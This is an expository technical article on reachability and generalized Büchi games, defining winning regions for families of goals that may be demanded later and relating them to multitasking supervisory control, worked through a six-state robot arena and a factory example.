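# Uncertainty about which goal will be demanded: intersecting winning regions and generalized reachability games

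## Reachability goals, winning regions and a goal not yet named

A reachability game is a two-player game on a finite directed graph, in which one player tries to move a token to a target state and the other tries to keep it away. Computer scientists use games on graphs to design controllers, where the controller is the first player and its physical surroundings are the second. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, list warehouse robots, reconfigurable factories and adaptive cruise control among the applications.

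In the basic problem, the controller is given its target at the start. Suppose instead that there are several possible targets and somebody will name one later. Until then, the controller must stay in states from which it could still reach whichever one is named. The states from which it can reach a particular target form that target's winning region, so the controller must stay in the intersection of the winning regions. Keeping many targets within reach also resembles what some writers on AI safety mean by power, the ability to achieve many different goals, though the resemblance needs checking.

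In the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) credit backward induction to Zermelo and trace the link between games and controllers to a problem that Alonzo Church posed in 1957. The problem was to construct a system that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs according to a given logical specification. Robert McNaughton recast this in 1965 as a game between the system and its environment. Lawrence Landweber found an error in McNaughton's proof, and McNaughton left it to him to publish the complete solution.

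### Arenas, plays and strategies

An arena is a finite directed graph whose states are divided between two players, the agent and the environment. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so a move is always possible. A token starts on some state. The player who controls the token's current state moves it along one of that state's outgoing edges, and this repeats forever. The resulting infinite sequence of states is a play. Both players see every move, and nothing happens by chance. The game papers usually call the players Eve and Adam, whose initials recall the logical symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for all").

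In *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games*, Fijalkow and Horn (2010) use the second player to represent uncertainty. Wherever the controller cannot choose how the system evolves, they assume the worst and let an opponent choose. The real environment need not be hostile, but a guarantee that holds against this opponent holds however the environment behaves. The drawback is caution, because the agent may have to turn down a route that would nearly always have worked.

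A strategy is a rule that specifies a player's next move after every finite history ending in one of that player's states. The move may depend on the whole history. A positional strategy depends only on the current state, and it is all the agent needs for a single reachability goal.

A reachability goal is a set of target states T_i. A play achieves the goal if it visits a state in T_i. There is no deadline, and what happens after the visit does not matter. The agent wins from a state if it has a single strategy that guarantees a visit to T_i whatever the environment does, so it is not enough that some path leads from the state to T_i. The winning region W_i is the set of states from which the agent wins.

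### The attractor

To find W_i one works backwards from the target, adding states in rounds. The set obtained in this way is the attractor of T_i. The starting set is T_i itself, and each round adds two kinds of state:

- an agent state joins if some successor is already in the set;
- an environment state joins if all of its successors are already in the set.

The two rules differ because the agent chooses its own move and so needs only one good one, whereas the environment will use any bad move it has. The set never shrinks, and with n states it stops growing after at most n − 1 rounds, when it equals the attractor. A state's rank is the round in which it joins the set, and target states have rank 0.

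The proof that the attractor equals the winning region consists of two short arguments, which Bertrand and colleagues give in one lemma. The first shows that the agent wins from every state in the attractor. An agent state of rank k ≥ 1 was added to the attractor because it has a successor of lower rank, and the agent moves to that successor. At an environment state of rank k ≥ 1, all successors have lower rank, so any move the environment makes also lowers the rank. From a state of rank k, the token therefore reaches T_i within k moves. This strategy is positional and keeps the token inside the attractor until it reaches T_i.

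The other argument shows that the agent cannot force a win from any state outside the attractor. If such a state belongs to the agent, all of its successors are also outside, because one successor inside would have been enough to add the state to the attractor. If it belongs to the environment, at least one successor is outside, and the environment can move there. The environment can therefore keep the token outside the attractor forever. Since all of T_i lies inside the attractor, the play never visits it. Every state is therefore winning for exactly one of the two players.

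An efficient program for computing a winning region keeps a counter at each environment state for the successors already in the region, and adds the state when the counter reaches its number of outgoing edges. It processes each edge only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of edges. Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook's published edition, calls this linear-time algorithm "the most fundamental result in the book". For a family of k goals, one runs it k times.

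### A six-state arena

A small example will serve for everything that follows. It has six states, h, w, p, d, a and b, and the agent controls all of them. The edges are:

- from h to h, w and d;
- from w to h and p;
- from p to p and h;
- from d to a and b;
- from a to a only, and from b to b only.

As an example, a robot moves through a building. The hall h opens on a walkway w, which leads to a charging point p, and the robot can come back from there. The hall also has a one-way door onto a landing d, whose only exits lead into two rooms, a and b. Neither room has a way out.

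The three goals are T1 = {p}, T2 = {a} and T3 = {b}. The table shows which states join each goal's attractor in each round.

| Round | T1 = {p} | T2 = {a} | T3 = {b} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | a | b |
| 1 | w | d | d |
| 2 | h | h | h |
| 3 | none | w, p | w, p |
| Winning region | W1 = {h, w, p} | W2 = {h, w, p, d, a} | W3 = {h, w, p, d, b} |

In the first column, w joins because it has an edge to p, and h joins one round later because it has an edge to w. The landing d never joins, because both of its exits lead to rooms from which the robot cannot return. In the second column, which starts from a, d joins first, then h, then the two states that can reach h in one move, while room b never joins. The third column is the same with a and b exchanged.

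When the agent controls every state, only the first of the two joining rules applies, and the attractor is the set of states with a path to the target. The second rule would apply if the environment controlled d, as if somebody else decided which room the robot enters. For T2, the landing d could then join only if both a and b were in the set, and b never joins. The computation would stop at once, with W2 = {a} and, by the same reasoning, W3 = {b}. If the target were instead {a, b}, a single goal with two target states, d would join in the first round and every state would be winning. The agent could therefore force the token into one of the two rooms but could not choose which. W1 would not change, because the computation for p never uses d. In what follows, the agent controls d again.

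### The safety constraint inside a single goal

Theorists of these games distinguish reachability, where something good must eventually happen, from safety, where something bad must never happen. A reachability goal also carries a safety constraint, because the agent loses its guarantee of reaching T_i if the token leaves W_i before visiting T_i. Outside W_i, the environment has a strategy that keeps the token away from T_i forever. The agent might still reach T_i if the environment doesn't use that strategy. The six-state arena has no opponent to make such a mistake, so the loss there is final, and a robot that steps from h to d will never charge at p.

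Only the agent can cause this loss. Before the visit, the environment cannot move out of W_i, because an environment state joins W_i only if all of its successors are in W_i. Anand and colleagues call an edge unsafe if it leads from an agent state inside the winning region to a state outside it. In the six-state arena, each goal has exactly one unsafe edge: h to d for T1, d to b for T2, and d to a for T3.

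For a pure safety objective, such as staying within a given set of states for ever, a strategy that starts in the winning region wins if and only if it takes no unsafe edge. For a reachability objective, avoiding unsafe edges is not enough. A robot that circles at h for ever takes no unsafe edge for T1 but never reaches p.

Anand and colleagues address this gap for a stronger objective, visiting a target set infinitely often. They add a second kind of local rule, the live group, which is a set of edges that lead towards the target. If the play passes through the starting points of these edges infinitely often, it must also take one of the edges infinitely often. For a single visit to p, a similar rule would let the robot delay each move any finite number of times. But if it keeps returning to h, it must eventually take the edge to w, and if it keeps returning to w, it must eventually take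 the edge to p.

The safety constraint ends once the agent has visited the target, which matters when the goal is still unknown. Target states enter the attractor in round 0, regardless of where their edges lead. If a target state t belongs to the environment and its only edge goes to a dead end, the agent wins at t because it is already there, but one move later it is outside W_i. This does no harm if t is known to be the goal. But if the agent is waiting to learn whether t will be the goal, and only visits after the announcement count, then t is a bad place to wait even though it lies in the winning region.

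The same constraint holds when chance replaces the opponent. In a Markov decision process, which Bertrand and colleagues describe as a "1½-player game", the agent chooses an action and fixed probabilities determine the next state. Winning may then mean reaching T_i with probability 1. Before it reaches T_i, a winning strategy must have probability zero of entering any state from which no strategy wins.

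### When any goal in a family may be demanded

An agent with a known goal has to stay inside W_i until it visits T_i, and has to make progress towards T_i. An agent still waiting for its goal can postpone making progress, since a reachability goal has no deadline, but it cannot postpone staying inside W_i. The robot in the hall loses nothing by circling at h while it waits, but if it steps through the door it gives up T1, whether or not T1 would have been demanded.

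Anand and colleagues study a related problem in controller design, where new objectives arrive after the designer has already computed a strategy for the earlier ones. They argue that most earlier methods preserve too few of the possible behaviours to satisfy later objectives. A single strategy that satisfies the first objective may needlessly rule out the second. They instead keep a template, a set of local rules about edges that covers infinitely many winning strategies, and combine it with the template for each new objective. The method is incomplete, so it returns no solution for some solvable problems, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 of their benchmark instances. In their setting, the agent has to satisfy every objective, old and new. If somebody will instead demand one goal from a family, the agent has to be able to satisfy any of them, but perhaps only one in the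 end.

Zhu and De Giacomo, in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, come closer to this. They separate an agent's duties, the tasks it must fulfil, from its rights, the tasks it may choose to fulfil, such as recharging its battery. The agent must carry out its duties while remaining able to switch to exercising a right during execution. A right is thus a goal that the agent keeps achievable without necessarily pursuing it. However, the agent itself chooses whether to exercise a right, whereas here it has no say in which goal will be demanded.

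The question is what an agent may do when any goal in a family T_1 to T_k may be demanded. The six-state arena gives part of the answer. The edge from h to d is unsafe for T_1, and each of the two exits from d is unsafe for one of the remaining goals, so a robot at d has to give up a or b on its next move. A robot that must stay ready for all three goals therefore has to avoid the door. How far this reasoning applies to other arenas depends on when the demand arrives, whether a visit made before the demand counts, and whether another demand may follow once the agent has met the first.

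## Four meanings of keeping every goal open, and the region each one permits

While an agent doesn't know its goal, the region of the arena it may move in depends on when it learns the goal, if it ever does. There are four cases, each with its own region.

| When the demand comes | What the agent must be able to force | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Once, now | a visit to whichever goal somebody names | intersection region I |
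| Once, at an unknown later time | a play that stays in I until then | waiting region K |
| Never | visits to all the goals in a single play | all-goals region G |
| Again and again | a visit to the right goal after every demand | repeated-demand region R |

When a goal is named, a visit counts if the token is on a target state at that moment or reaches one later. A visit that ended before the announcement does not count.

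The computations all use one operation, Cpre, which gives the controllable predecessors of a set of states. For a set X, Cpre(X) is the set of states from which the agent can ensure that the next state is in X. These are the states that meet one of the attractor's two joining rules when X is the set built so far.

### A goal named now

If somebody names the goal on this move, the token must be in the winning region of every goal that might come up:

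I = W_1 ∩ W_2 ∩ … ∩ W_k

For an arena with m edges, finding I takes time proportional to km. The agent picks its strategy after it hears the goal, so it can use a different strategy for each goal.

The intersection region I restricts only where the agent is when the goal is announced. After that, the agent can ignore the other goals, and it may have to leave I to reach its own. In the six-state arena, if only the two rooms may be demanded, the family is {T2, T3} and I is {h, w, p, d}. A robot on the landing d can reach either room in one move, but both rooms lie outside I.

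### A goal named later

Suppose the robot is at d and no goal has been demanded yet. Each goal has a good next move from d, so d belongs to I. But no single move suits both goals, and d has no loop, so the robot cannot wait there for the demand.

The waiting region K leaves out such states. It is the largest subset X of I whose states are all in Cpre(X), which means that the agent can keep the play in X for as long as it likes. Bertrand and colleagues call a set with this property a trap for Adam, the second player, because he cannot force the play out of it. They point out that the intersection of two traps may not be a trap, and the two rooms are an example. The agent can stay forever in either W2 or W3, but not in their intersection. The union of two traps is always a trap, because each state keeps the successors it had in its own set, so I contains a single largest trap.

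To find K, start with I, delete every state that is not a controllable predecessor of the current set, and repeat until nothing changes. For {T2, T3}, the first pass deletes d, both of whose successors are outside I. The second pass deletes nothing, because h still has its loop and its edge to w. So K = {h, w, p}. In the usual notation for fixed points, which are sets that an operation leaves unchanged,

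W_i = μY. (T_i ∪ Cpre(Y))

K = νX. (I ∩ Cpre(X))

Here μ denotes the least fixed point, found by starting from the empty set and adding states, and ν denotes the greatest fixed point, found by starting from all states and removing states. The states outside K are exactly those from which the environment can force the play out of I, so one more attractor computation, for the environment, finds them in linear time.

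After j passes, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay in I for another j moves, which is enough if it knows that the goal will be announced within j moves. The landing is acceptable for j = 0 but not for j = 1. Every pass that changes the set deletes at least one state, so in an arena with n states the set stops changing after at most n passes. A promise to name the goal within n moves therefore permits no more states than no promise at all.

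The first pass can delete a state of I only if it is an agent state like d, where the good moves differ from goal to goal, or a target state, which the attractor includes wherever its edges lead. No other environment state is deleted in this pass, because the environment cannot leave a winning region before play reaches the target. Later passes delete the states from which the agent cannot avoid those already deleted.

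As with any safety objective, K also gives the agent a simple rule. Until the announcement, it can take any edge that leads to a state in K. If it has another task in the meantime, it can play an ordinary reachability game inside K. For example, the robot can charge at p while it waits for one of the two rooms to be announced.

The published work closest to K is Zhu and De Giacomo's construction for duties and rights. For a cleaning robot with a right to recharge, they compute a cleaning strategy that never leaves the region from which the robot can both clean and recharge. They also store that region, so that the robot can switch to a recharging strategy whenever it chooses. The requirement is stricter than K in one respect, because a robot that goes to recharge must still finish cleaning, while an agent in K only has to achieve the goal that somebody eventually names. Zhu and De Giacomo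 start from logical formulas rather than a finished graph, and their problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas. The synthesis problem is already this hard without rights.

### No announcement at all

If nobody ever names the goal, the agent can be sure of reaching it only by visiting every target set. The all-goals region G consists of the states from which a single strategy forces all these visits, in any order. In I, the agent chooses its strategy after learning the goal, so it can use a different one for each goal.

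The robot can visit both the charging point and room a, the family {T1, T2}, from the hall. It takes the walkway to p, returns to h, and then goes through d to a. It must visit p first because there is no way back from a. So G = {h, w, p}.

On this route the robot ends up in states outside both I and G, which is allowed because it has already charged by then. G is therefore a set of safe starting points, and the play may leave it. What the agent may do later depends on which goals it has already visited, and keeping track of these visits makes G harder to compute than the other regions. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) proves that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

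G can be read off from the winning regions in two easy cases. Fijalkow and Horn observe that G = I if the environment controls every state. The agent then makes no choices, so its actions for different goals cannot conflict, and every play from a state in I visits every target set. In the second case, each goal has a single target state. Bose and colleagues show that G = I if the winning regions are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other, and that G is empty otherwise. To see why, take two goals with target states t and u. If the agent could force a visit to u from t, it could do so from every state in the winning region of t by going to t first, and the regions would be nested. If they are not nested, then each target lies outside the other's winning region. Whichever target the play visits first, the environment can then prevent a visit to the other.

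A visit made before the demand may also count. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each goal has a trigger, and if the trigger occurs, the agent must achieve the goal at some point in the play, before or after the trigger. If all the triggers may occur, the agent must be prepared to visit every goal, so the region is again G. If there can be only one demand, each goal need only be already visited or still winnable at every moment. An agent that stays in K meets this requirement because all goals remain winnable there. An agent that starts in G and follows its strategy for visiting all the goals also meets it, because that strategy still forces a visit to each goal it has not yet reached. The permitted region therefore includes all of K and all of G.

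### Demands without end

An agent that faces one demand after another must always remain able to meet the next one. Suppose that a new demand may arrive on any move after the agent has met the last one. The demands could then cycle through T_1, ..., T_k forever, so an agent that can meet every sequence of demands can force infinitely many visits to every target set. Conversely, an agent that visits every target set infinitely often eventually meets every demand, even if it ignores what is demanded.

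Visiting one target set infinitely often is a Büchi objective, which goes back to J. R. Büchi's work on automata in the early 1960s. Doing so for several target sets is a generalized Büchi objective. R is the winning region for this objective:

R = νZ. ⋂_{i=1..k} μY. ((T_i ∩ Cpre(Z)) ∪ Cpre(Y))

The part that begins with μY is an attractor, except that a target state counts only if the agent can go on from it to a state in Z. When the computation ends, Z is the set of states from which the agent can keep serving all the goals. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) explains a more general formula, in which the controller moves to states that bring it closer to goal j, or to winning states that satisfy goal j. That formula is for GR(1) specifications, which require the controller to serve its goals infinitely often only if certain things happen in the environment infinitely often.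 R is the case without any such assumption. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes the outermost part of the GR(1) computation as a search for a cycle that "repeatedly visits all guarantees", where the guarantees are the controller's goals.

The computation starts with Z equal to the whole arena. Every state is then in Cpre(Z), so the inner part consists of ordinary attractors and the first pass returns I, which is {h, w, p} for {T1, T2}. In the second pass, the robot can move from p to a state in Z, so p still counts as a target state for T1. But the only edge from a leads back to a, which is no longer in Z. T2 therefore has no usable target state, so its attractor is empty and R is too. The robot can charge and then enter room a, but it cannot charge again after that.

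Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2016), in *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games*, describe an equivalent method that works by deletion:

1. Compute the attractor of each target set in the current arena.
2. If some states lie outside the attractor of T_i, the environment can keep the play among them for ever without a visit to T_i. Delete them, together with every state from which the environment can force the play into them.
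3. Repeat on the smaller arena until every remaining state lies in the attractor of every target set.

The agent can then take the goals in rotation. It follows the attractor strategy for T_1 until it reaches T_1, does the same for each goal up to T_k, and then starts again. This needs some memory, even in tiny arenas. Bertrand and colleagues give an example with one state and two loops, where the agent must use both loops infinitely often but a positional strategy would pick the same loop every time. But k memory values are always enough, because the agent only has to remember which goal comes next. It doesn't need to record which goals it has visited, since in R it can still force a visit to every other goal after reaching any one of them. This is why R is easier to compute than G, although the task is more demanding.

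The deletion method takes time proportional to knm at worst. Chatterjee and colleagues improve this to kn², which helps when the graph has many edges, and give reasons to think that little further improvement is possible. On dense graphs, a substantially faster algorithm would break a widely believed conjecture about multiplying Boolean matrices. On sparse graphs, improving on the deletion method would require a breakthrough on the satisfiability problem for logical formulas, even if each goal has only one target state. The environment makes the problem hard. With about as many goals as states and small target sets, a sparse graph that the agent controls alone takes time proportional to m. For games under the same conditions, Chatterjee and colleagues derive a lower bound of roughly m² from the conjecture that no such breakthrough on satisfiability is possible.

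A fairness assumption about the environment's moves makes the environment less adversarial, and handling it need not take more computation. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (2022) keeps the nested form of the formula and changes one predecessor operation to account for the assumption. The resulting algorithm uses on the order of kn² operations on sets of states.

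I, K and R thus all take polynomial time, and only G does not have a known polynomial algorithm.

### How the regions fit together

R lies inside both K and G, and both lie inside I. Three of these four inclusions are immediate. K is a subset of I by definition. A strategy that forces a visit to every target set in one play also forces a visit to each one, so G is a subset of I. A strategy that forces infinitely many visits to every target set also forces at least one visit to each in the same play, so R is a subset of G.

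R is a subset of K. From any state in R, the agent has a strategy that forces infinitely many visits to every target set. After any number of moves under this strategy, infinitely many visits to each target set are still to come, so the current state is also in R. The agent can therefore keep the play in R forever. R is also a subset of I, since it is a subset of G. K is the largest subset of I in which the agent can stay, so it contains R.

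Neither of K and G contains the other, as two small arenas show. The agent controls every state in both.

In one arena, a fork f has a loop and edges to two sinks, a and b, whose only outgoing edges are loops. The goals are {a} and {b}. The agent can reach either sink from f and can wait at f as long as it likes, so K = {f}. But it can never visit both sinks, so G is empty.

The other arena has edges from s to x, from x to y, and from y to itself. The goals are {x} and {y}. The winning region of {x} is {s, x} and that of {y} is {s, x, y}, so I = {s, x}. The only play from s visits both goals, and so does the only play from x, so G = {s, x}. But from x the agent must move to y, where it can no longer reach x, so x is not in K. Neither is s, because its only edge leads to x, so K is empty. If s had a loop, the agent could wait there, and K would be {s}.

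The fork is therefore a good position if the goal is certain to be announced and a bad one if it never is. The reverse is true of the line. An agent that must be sure of serving the goal whether or not anyone names it cannot rely on one of these regions alone.

The next table gives the regions for several families of goals in the six-state arena. It includes one more goal, T4 = {w}, because R is empty for every family of two or more goals without it.

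| Goal family | I | K | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T1, T4} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} |
| {T1, T2} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} | empty |
| {T2, T3} | {h, w, p, d} | {h, w, p} | empty | empty |
| {T1, T2, T3} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} | empty | empty |

The robot can serve {T1, T4} forever by cycling from h to w to p and back to h. With {T1, T2}, it can succeed from the same three states if it has to wait or visit both goals, but it cannot serve repeated demands. So a state in both K and G may lie outside R.

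### When a further goal costs something

Adding a goal with winning region W to the family replaces the intersection region I with I ∩ W. The new region is never larger than I, and it equals I exactly when W contains I.

Adding a new goal is certain to leave I unchanged if the agent can force a visit to that goal from every target state of some goal T_i already in the family. The agent can then go to T_i first and on to the new goal, so W_i lies inside W. In the six-state arena, the charging point is such a goal. With T1 alone, I is {h, w, p}, and adding either room or both changes nothing, because a robot at p can still get to both.

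When the same goals are added in the order T2, T3, T1, I shrinks with each goal after the first. With T2 alone, I is {h, w, p, d, a}. Adding T3 removes a, from which the robot cannot reach b, and adding T1 then removes d, from which it cannot reach p.

Nested regions are sufficient but not necessary for I to stay the same when a goal is added. For example, the goal {d}, the landing itself, has the winning region {h, w, p, d}. This region contains neither W2, which includes a, nor W3, which includes b. But it contains everything W2 and W3 have in common, so adding {d} to the family {T2, T3} leaves I unchanged.

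The size of the family is therefore a poor guide to how restrictive it is. For each state outside I, there is at least one goal that the agent cannot force from there. Selecting one such goal per state gives a subfamily with the same intersection region I, and in an arena with n states this subfamily has at most n goals. For example, if a family has a million goals on 100 states, some subfamily of at most 100 of its goals has the same intersection region.

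Adding a goal to the family cannot enlarge K, G or R either, but they need not shrink at the same time as I. Adding T1 to {T2, T3} removes d from I but leaves K unchanged, because d was already outside K. Adding T2 to {T1} leaves I, K and G at {h, w, p}, but R shrinks from {h, w, p} to the empty set, because the robot can charge any number of times until it has to enter room a. Whether an extra goal restricts the agent therefore depends on the timing of demands as well as on the arena.

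### When every reachable state is a goal

In the extreme case, the agent might be asked for anything it could bring about. Suppose the agent controls every state and starts at s, and each state it can reach from s is a separate goal. The winning region for a single target state v is the set of states with a path to v.

The answer involves strongly connected components, which are the largest possible sets of states in which each state has a path to every other. De Giacomo and colleagues note that one can divide a graph into these components in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of edges, so this case doesn't require computing a separate attractor for each goal.

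The states of I that the agent can reach from s are exactly those in the component of s. If the agent has moved from s to a state u in I, there must be a path from u back to s, because s is itself one of the goals, so u is in the component of s. Conversely, if u is in the component of s, the agent can go from u to s and from there to every state it could reach at the start, so all goals remain winnable.

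Once the agent takes an edge out of the component, it can never return. It loses at least one goal, the start state, so an agent that has to keep every goal open may not take such an edge, however many new places it could then reach. Inside the component it may move freely, even when it cannot directly undo a move, because some route leads back.

In the six-state arena with start state h, all six states are reachable and the component of h is {h, w, p}. The door is again out of bounds. But T1 alone already rules it out, so in this arena the agent loses nothing in I by going from one goal to six.

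An agent that must wait for the announcement also needs states in which it can wait. De Giacomo and colleagues call a state transient if no path of one or more steps leads from it back to itself, and recurrent otherwise. If s is recurrent, the agent can keep moving within its component forever, and the reachable part of K is the whole component. If s is transient, the component consists of s alone, and the first move breaks the requirement. For example, a robot that starts at d can reach d, a and b, but it cannot return to d after its first move.

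The condition is even stricter for repeated demands. The start state must be recurrent and every reachable state must lie in its component, so the agent can never take an irreversible step. If nobody ever names the goal, the agent may take irreversible steps, but it must be able to pass through all the reachable components one after another. The six-state arena fails this test because a and b lie on separate branches.

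When the game includes an environment, the agent must be able to force its return, not just have a path back. For example, suppose an environment state e has edges to u and v, each of which has a single edge back to e. The three states form one strongly connected component, but the environment can always choose u, so the agent cannot force a visit to v from e or u. Likewise, it cannot force a visit to u from e or v. If u and v are both goals, I is already empty.

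The result also depends on how much detail the states record. If each state of the robot's arena included the number of moves made so far, up to some maximum, no state would recur before the count reached that maximum. Every move before then would be irreversible, so even circling in the hall would violate the requirement. The same would be true if the states recorded battery wear that only increases. Under such a description, a goal is to be in a particular place at a particular count or level of wear, and no agent can keep all such goals open as time passes. The rule against irreversible steps is only useful if the goals leave out some differences between states, so that being at h now and at h later can count as the same thing.

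## Controller design: supervisors that keep every task completable

Control engineers face a version of the repeated-demand problem. A controller that prevents accidents in a factory may also prevent the factory from ever finishing one of its products. Supervisory control, a branch of engineering that P. J. Ramadge and W. M. Wonham founded in the 1980s, deals with this problem. It treats a machine as a discrete-event system, which changes state only when an event occurs, such as a part arriving or a drill stopping. In *Multitasking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, De Queiroz, Cury and Wonham (2005) extended the theory from one class of tasks to several, each of which must stay completable.

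### Supervisors and coloured tasks

The uncontrolled system, or plant, is a finite graph whose edges are labeled with events. A supervisor follows the events as they occur and decides which ones to allow next. It can disable controllable events but must always allow every uncontrollable one. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) restates this standard definition. For example, a supervisor might be able to stop a machine from starting a job but not from finishing one. A plant state can have outgoing edges of both kinds, whereas each state of a game arena belongs to one player. A supervisor can only forbid events, so if it allows several, the theory doesn't specify which of them occurs.

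When there is only one class of tasks, engineers mark the states in which a task is complete, and a system is nonblocking if every state it can reach has a path to a marked state. Singer (2008), in *Supervisor synthesis for discrete event systems with colored marking*, uses a lift to show why one kind of mark is not enough for several tasks. The lift must always be able to move, and its doors must always be able to open. If the designer marks "moving" in the lift model and "open" in the door model, the combined model has marks only in states where the lift moves with its doors open, which the safety rules forbid. Marking every state in which either task is complete is too weak, because the doors could then stay shut for ever.

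De Queiroz and colleagues therefore give each class of tasks its own colour. A coloured marking generator is a plant in which each state carries a set of colours, possibly empty, for the tasks that are complete there. The states with a given colour correspond to a target set T_i. Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can generate, and L_c the set of those that end in a state with colour c. The system is strongly nonblocking if

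L = pre(L_c) for every colour c,

where pre(L_c) contains every sequence that some continuation turns into a member of L_c. In other words, whatever has happened so far, each task can still be completed, though "not necessarily in the same way", as Schmidt, de Queiroz and Cury (2007) put it in *Hierarchical and Decentralized Multitasking Control of Discrete Event Systems*. One continuation may complete one task and a different continuation another.

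The condition also applies to sequences that have just completed a task, so every task must be completable again afterwards. In the six-state arena with all events controllable, this rules out the family {T1, T2} (the charging point and room a), for the same reason that the repeated-demand region R is empty there. For {T1, T4} (the charging point and the walkway), disabling the door is enough to meet the condition.

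### The least restrictive supervisor

If any strongly nonblocking supervisor exists, one of them allows every event sequence that any of the others allows. Suppose L and L′ are sets of event sequences, each permitted by some strongly nonblocking supervisor. Any sequence in their union belongs to one of them, say L. For each colour, L contains a continuation of the sequence that reaches it. L also contains every extension of the sequence by an uncontrollable event that can follow it. Since the union contains L, it is strongly nonblocking and excludes no uncontrollable event. The same argument works for any number of such sets, so the union of all of them is the largest. It is called the supremal controllable and strongly nonblocking behaviour.

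The intersection of two strongly nonblocking supervisors is not always strongly nonblocking. If two routes lead to the only coloured state, one supervisor may allow only the first route and another only the second. Each is strongly nonblocking, but their intersection allows neither route.

A pruning algorithm finds the largest behaviour:

1. Combine the plant with the safety specification in one graph, and delete the states that the specification forbids.
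2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat until there are no more.
3. For each colour, search backwards from the states that carry it. Keep only the states that all these searches reach.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2.

Singer's software carries out step 3 by running one search per colour and intersecting the results. When the deletions stop, the supervisor disables each controllable event that leads to a deleted state. If the initial state has been deleted, no supervisor can keep every task completable. With k colours, n states and m edges, the running time is at most proportional to knm. The deletion method for R uses nearly the same loop, but it computes an attractor where step 3 uses an ordinary backward search.

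The steps must be repeated because one deletion can cause others. Suppose the robot has the tasks {T1, T4}, but the edge from h to d is uncontrollable, as if the hall had a weak floor instead of a door. Step 3 first deletes d, a and b, which have no path to p. Step 2 then deletes h, because the supervisor cannot prevent the fall. Now p has no path to w, so step 3 deletes p. The next pass deletes w, because no charging point remains.

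### A factory with eight tasks

De Queiroz and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical factory, which Schmidt and colleagues describe in detail. A mill shapes blocks, and a lathe turns pegs into conical or cylindrical pins. An assembly machine joins blocks and pins into two products, one with a conical pin and one with a painted cylindrical pin. The factory also has three conveyors, a robot and a painting device, and eight buffers between the devices hold one part each.

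Of the eight colours, two stand for finishing one unit of each product, and four for emptying each of the first four buffers. Another requires that the mill and the lathe can always work at the same time. The last requires that the two buffers on the painting route can be empty together, with no pin in the painting device or on its conveyor.

The plant has 3,456 states, and the least restrictive supervisor has 45,504 because it also tracks the buffers. Schmidt and colleagues later replaced it with nine supervisors of at most five states each, computed from simplified models of parts of the factory. The largest model in that computation had 3,996 states. In this factory the nine supervisors together allow exactly what the single one does, but the method does not guarantee this for every plant. *Hierarchical multitasking control of discrete event systems* (Schmidt, de Queiroz and Cury, 2010)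 gives sufficient conditions for this equivalence.

De Queiroz and colleagues also consider reversibility as an alternative to strong nonblocking. A system is reversible if it can return to its initial state from every state it can reach. Any task that is completable from the initial state then remains completable, because the system can go back and start again. Checking reversibility takes one backward search from the initial state, instead of one for each colour.

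However, requiring reversibility also rules out harmless one-way steps. Suppose the robot starts at a loading dock with a one-way edge into the hall. With the door to the landing closed, it can charge and use the walkway repeatedly, but it cannot return to the dock. The system is therefore strongly nonblocking for {T1, T4} but not reversible. Requiring reversibility amounts to adding the initial state to the list of goals.

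### Possible completion and forced completion

For comparison with K and R, we treat the agent's edges as controllable events and the environment's edges as uncontrollable. We call a state supervisable if a strongly nonblocking supervisor exists for a plant that starts there.

Every state in R is supervisable. In R the agent can force a visit to each target set without leaving R, so a supervisor that keeps the play in R leaves at least one route to each colour. If the agent controls every state, every supervisable state is also in R, because the agent can follow any route. This converse assumes that the system always moves on, as in an arena. Otherwise a supervisor could halt the plant in a state that carries all the colours.

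With uncontrollable events, the two conditions can differ at every state of an arena. In the earlier three-state arena, the environment moves from e to u or v, and both lead back to e. This can model an inspection machine in which each part at e either passes (u) or fails (v), and the two tasks are to process a part of each kind. Whatever has happened so far, the next part may pass or fail, so the plant is strongly nonblocking without supervision and all three states are supervisable. But I, K and R are all empty, because the agent cannot force either result.

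| Arena and goals | K | R | Supervisable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states, {T1, T4} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} | {h, w, p} |
| Six states, {T1, T2} | {h, w, p} | empty | empty |
| Inspection machine, {u} and {v} | empty | empty | {e, u, v} |

A state can be in K without being supervisable, because after the demand the agent has to serve only one goal. A supervisable state can also lie outside K, because K requires that the agent be able to force the demanded goal whatever the environment does.

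Whether it is enough for every task to remain completable depends on what decides the uncontrollable events. If every allowed event has a fixed positive probability in each state, a strongly nonblocking system completes every task infinitely often with probability 1. An opponent, or a person who can block the agent, may prevent a task from ever being completed even though completing it always remains possible.

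Singer's second example shows the same gap in a building with two floors of five rooms each, which a cat and a mouse share. The supervisor opens and closes doors to keep the animals out of the same room while ensuring that both can always reach their food and return to their starting rooms. Four of the cat's moves are uncontrollable because those passages have no doors. The supervisor for each floor keeps 27 of 36 states, and the two together have 82 states. The supervisor never permanently cuts the cat off from its food, but it does not guarantee that the cat will go there.

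A supervisor may permit endless delay, such as circling in the hall, even when all events are controllable. An agent that chooses its own moves can end this delay by heading for p, but it cannot make the inspection machine fail a part.

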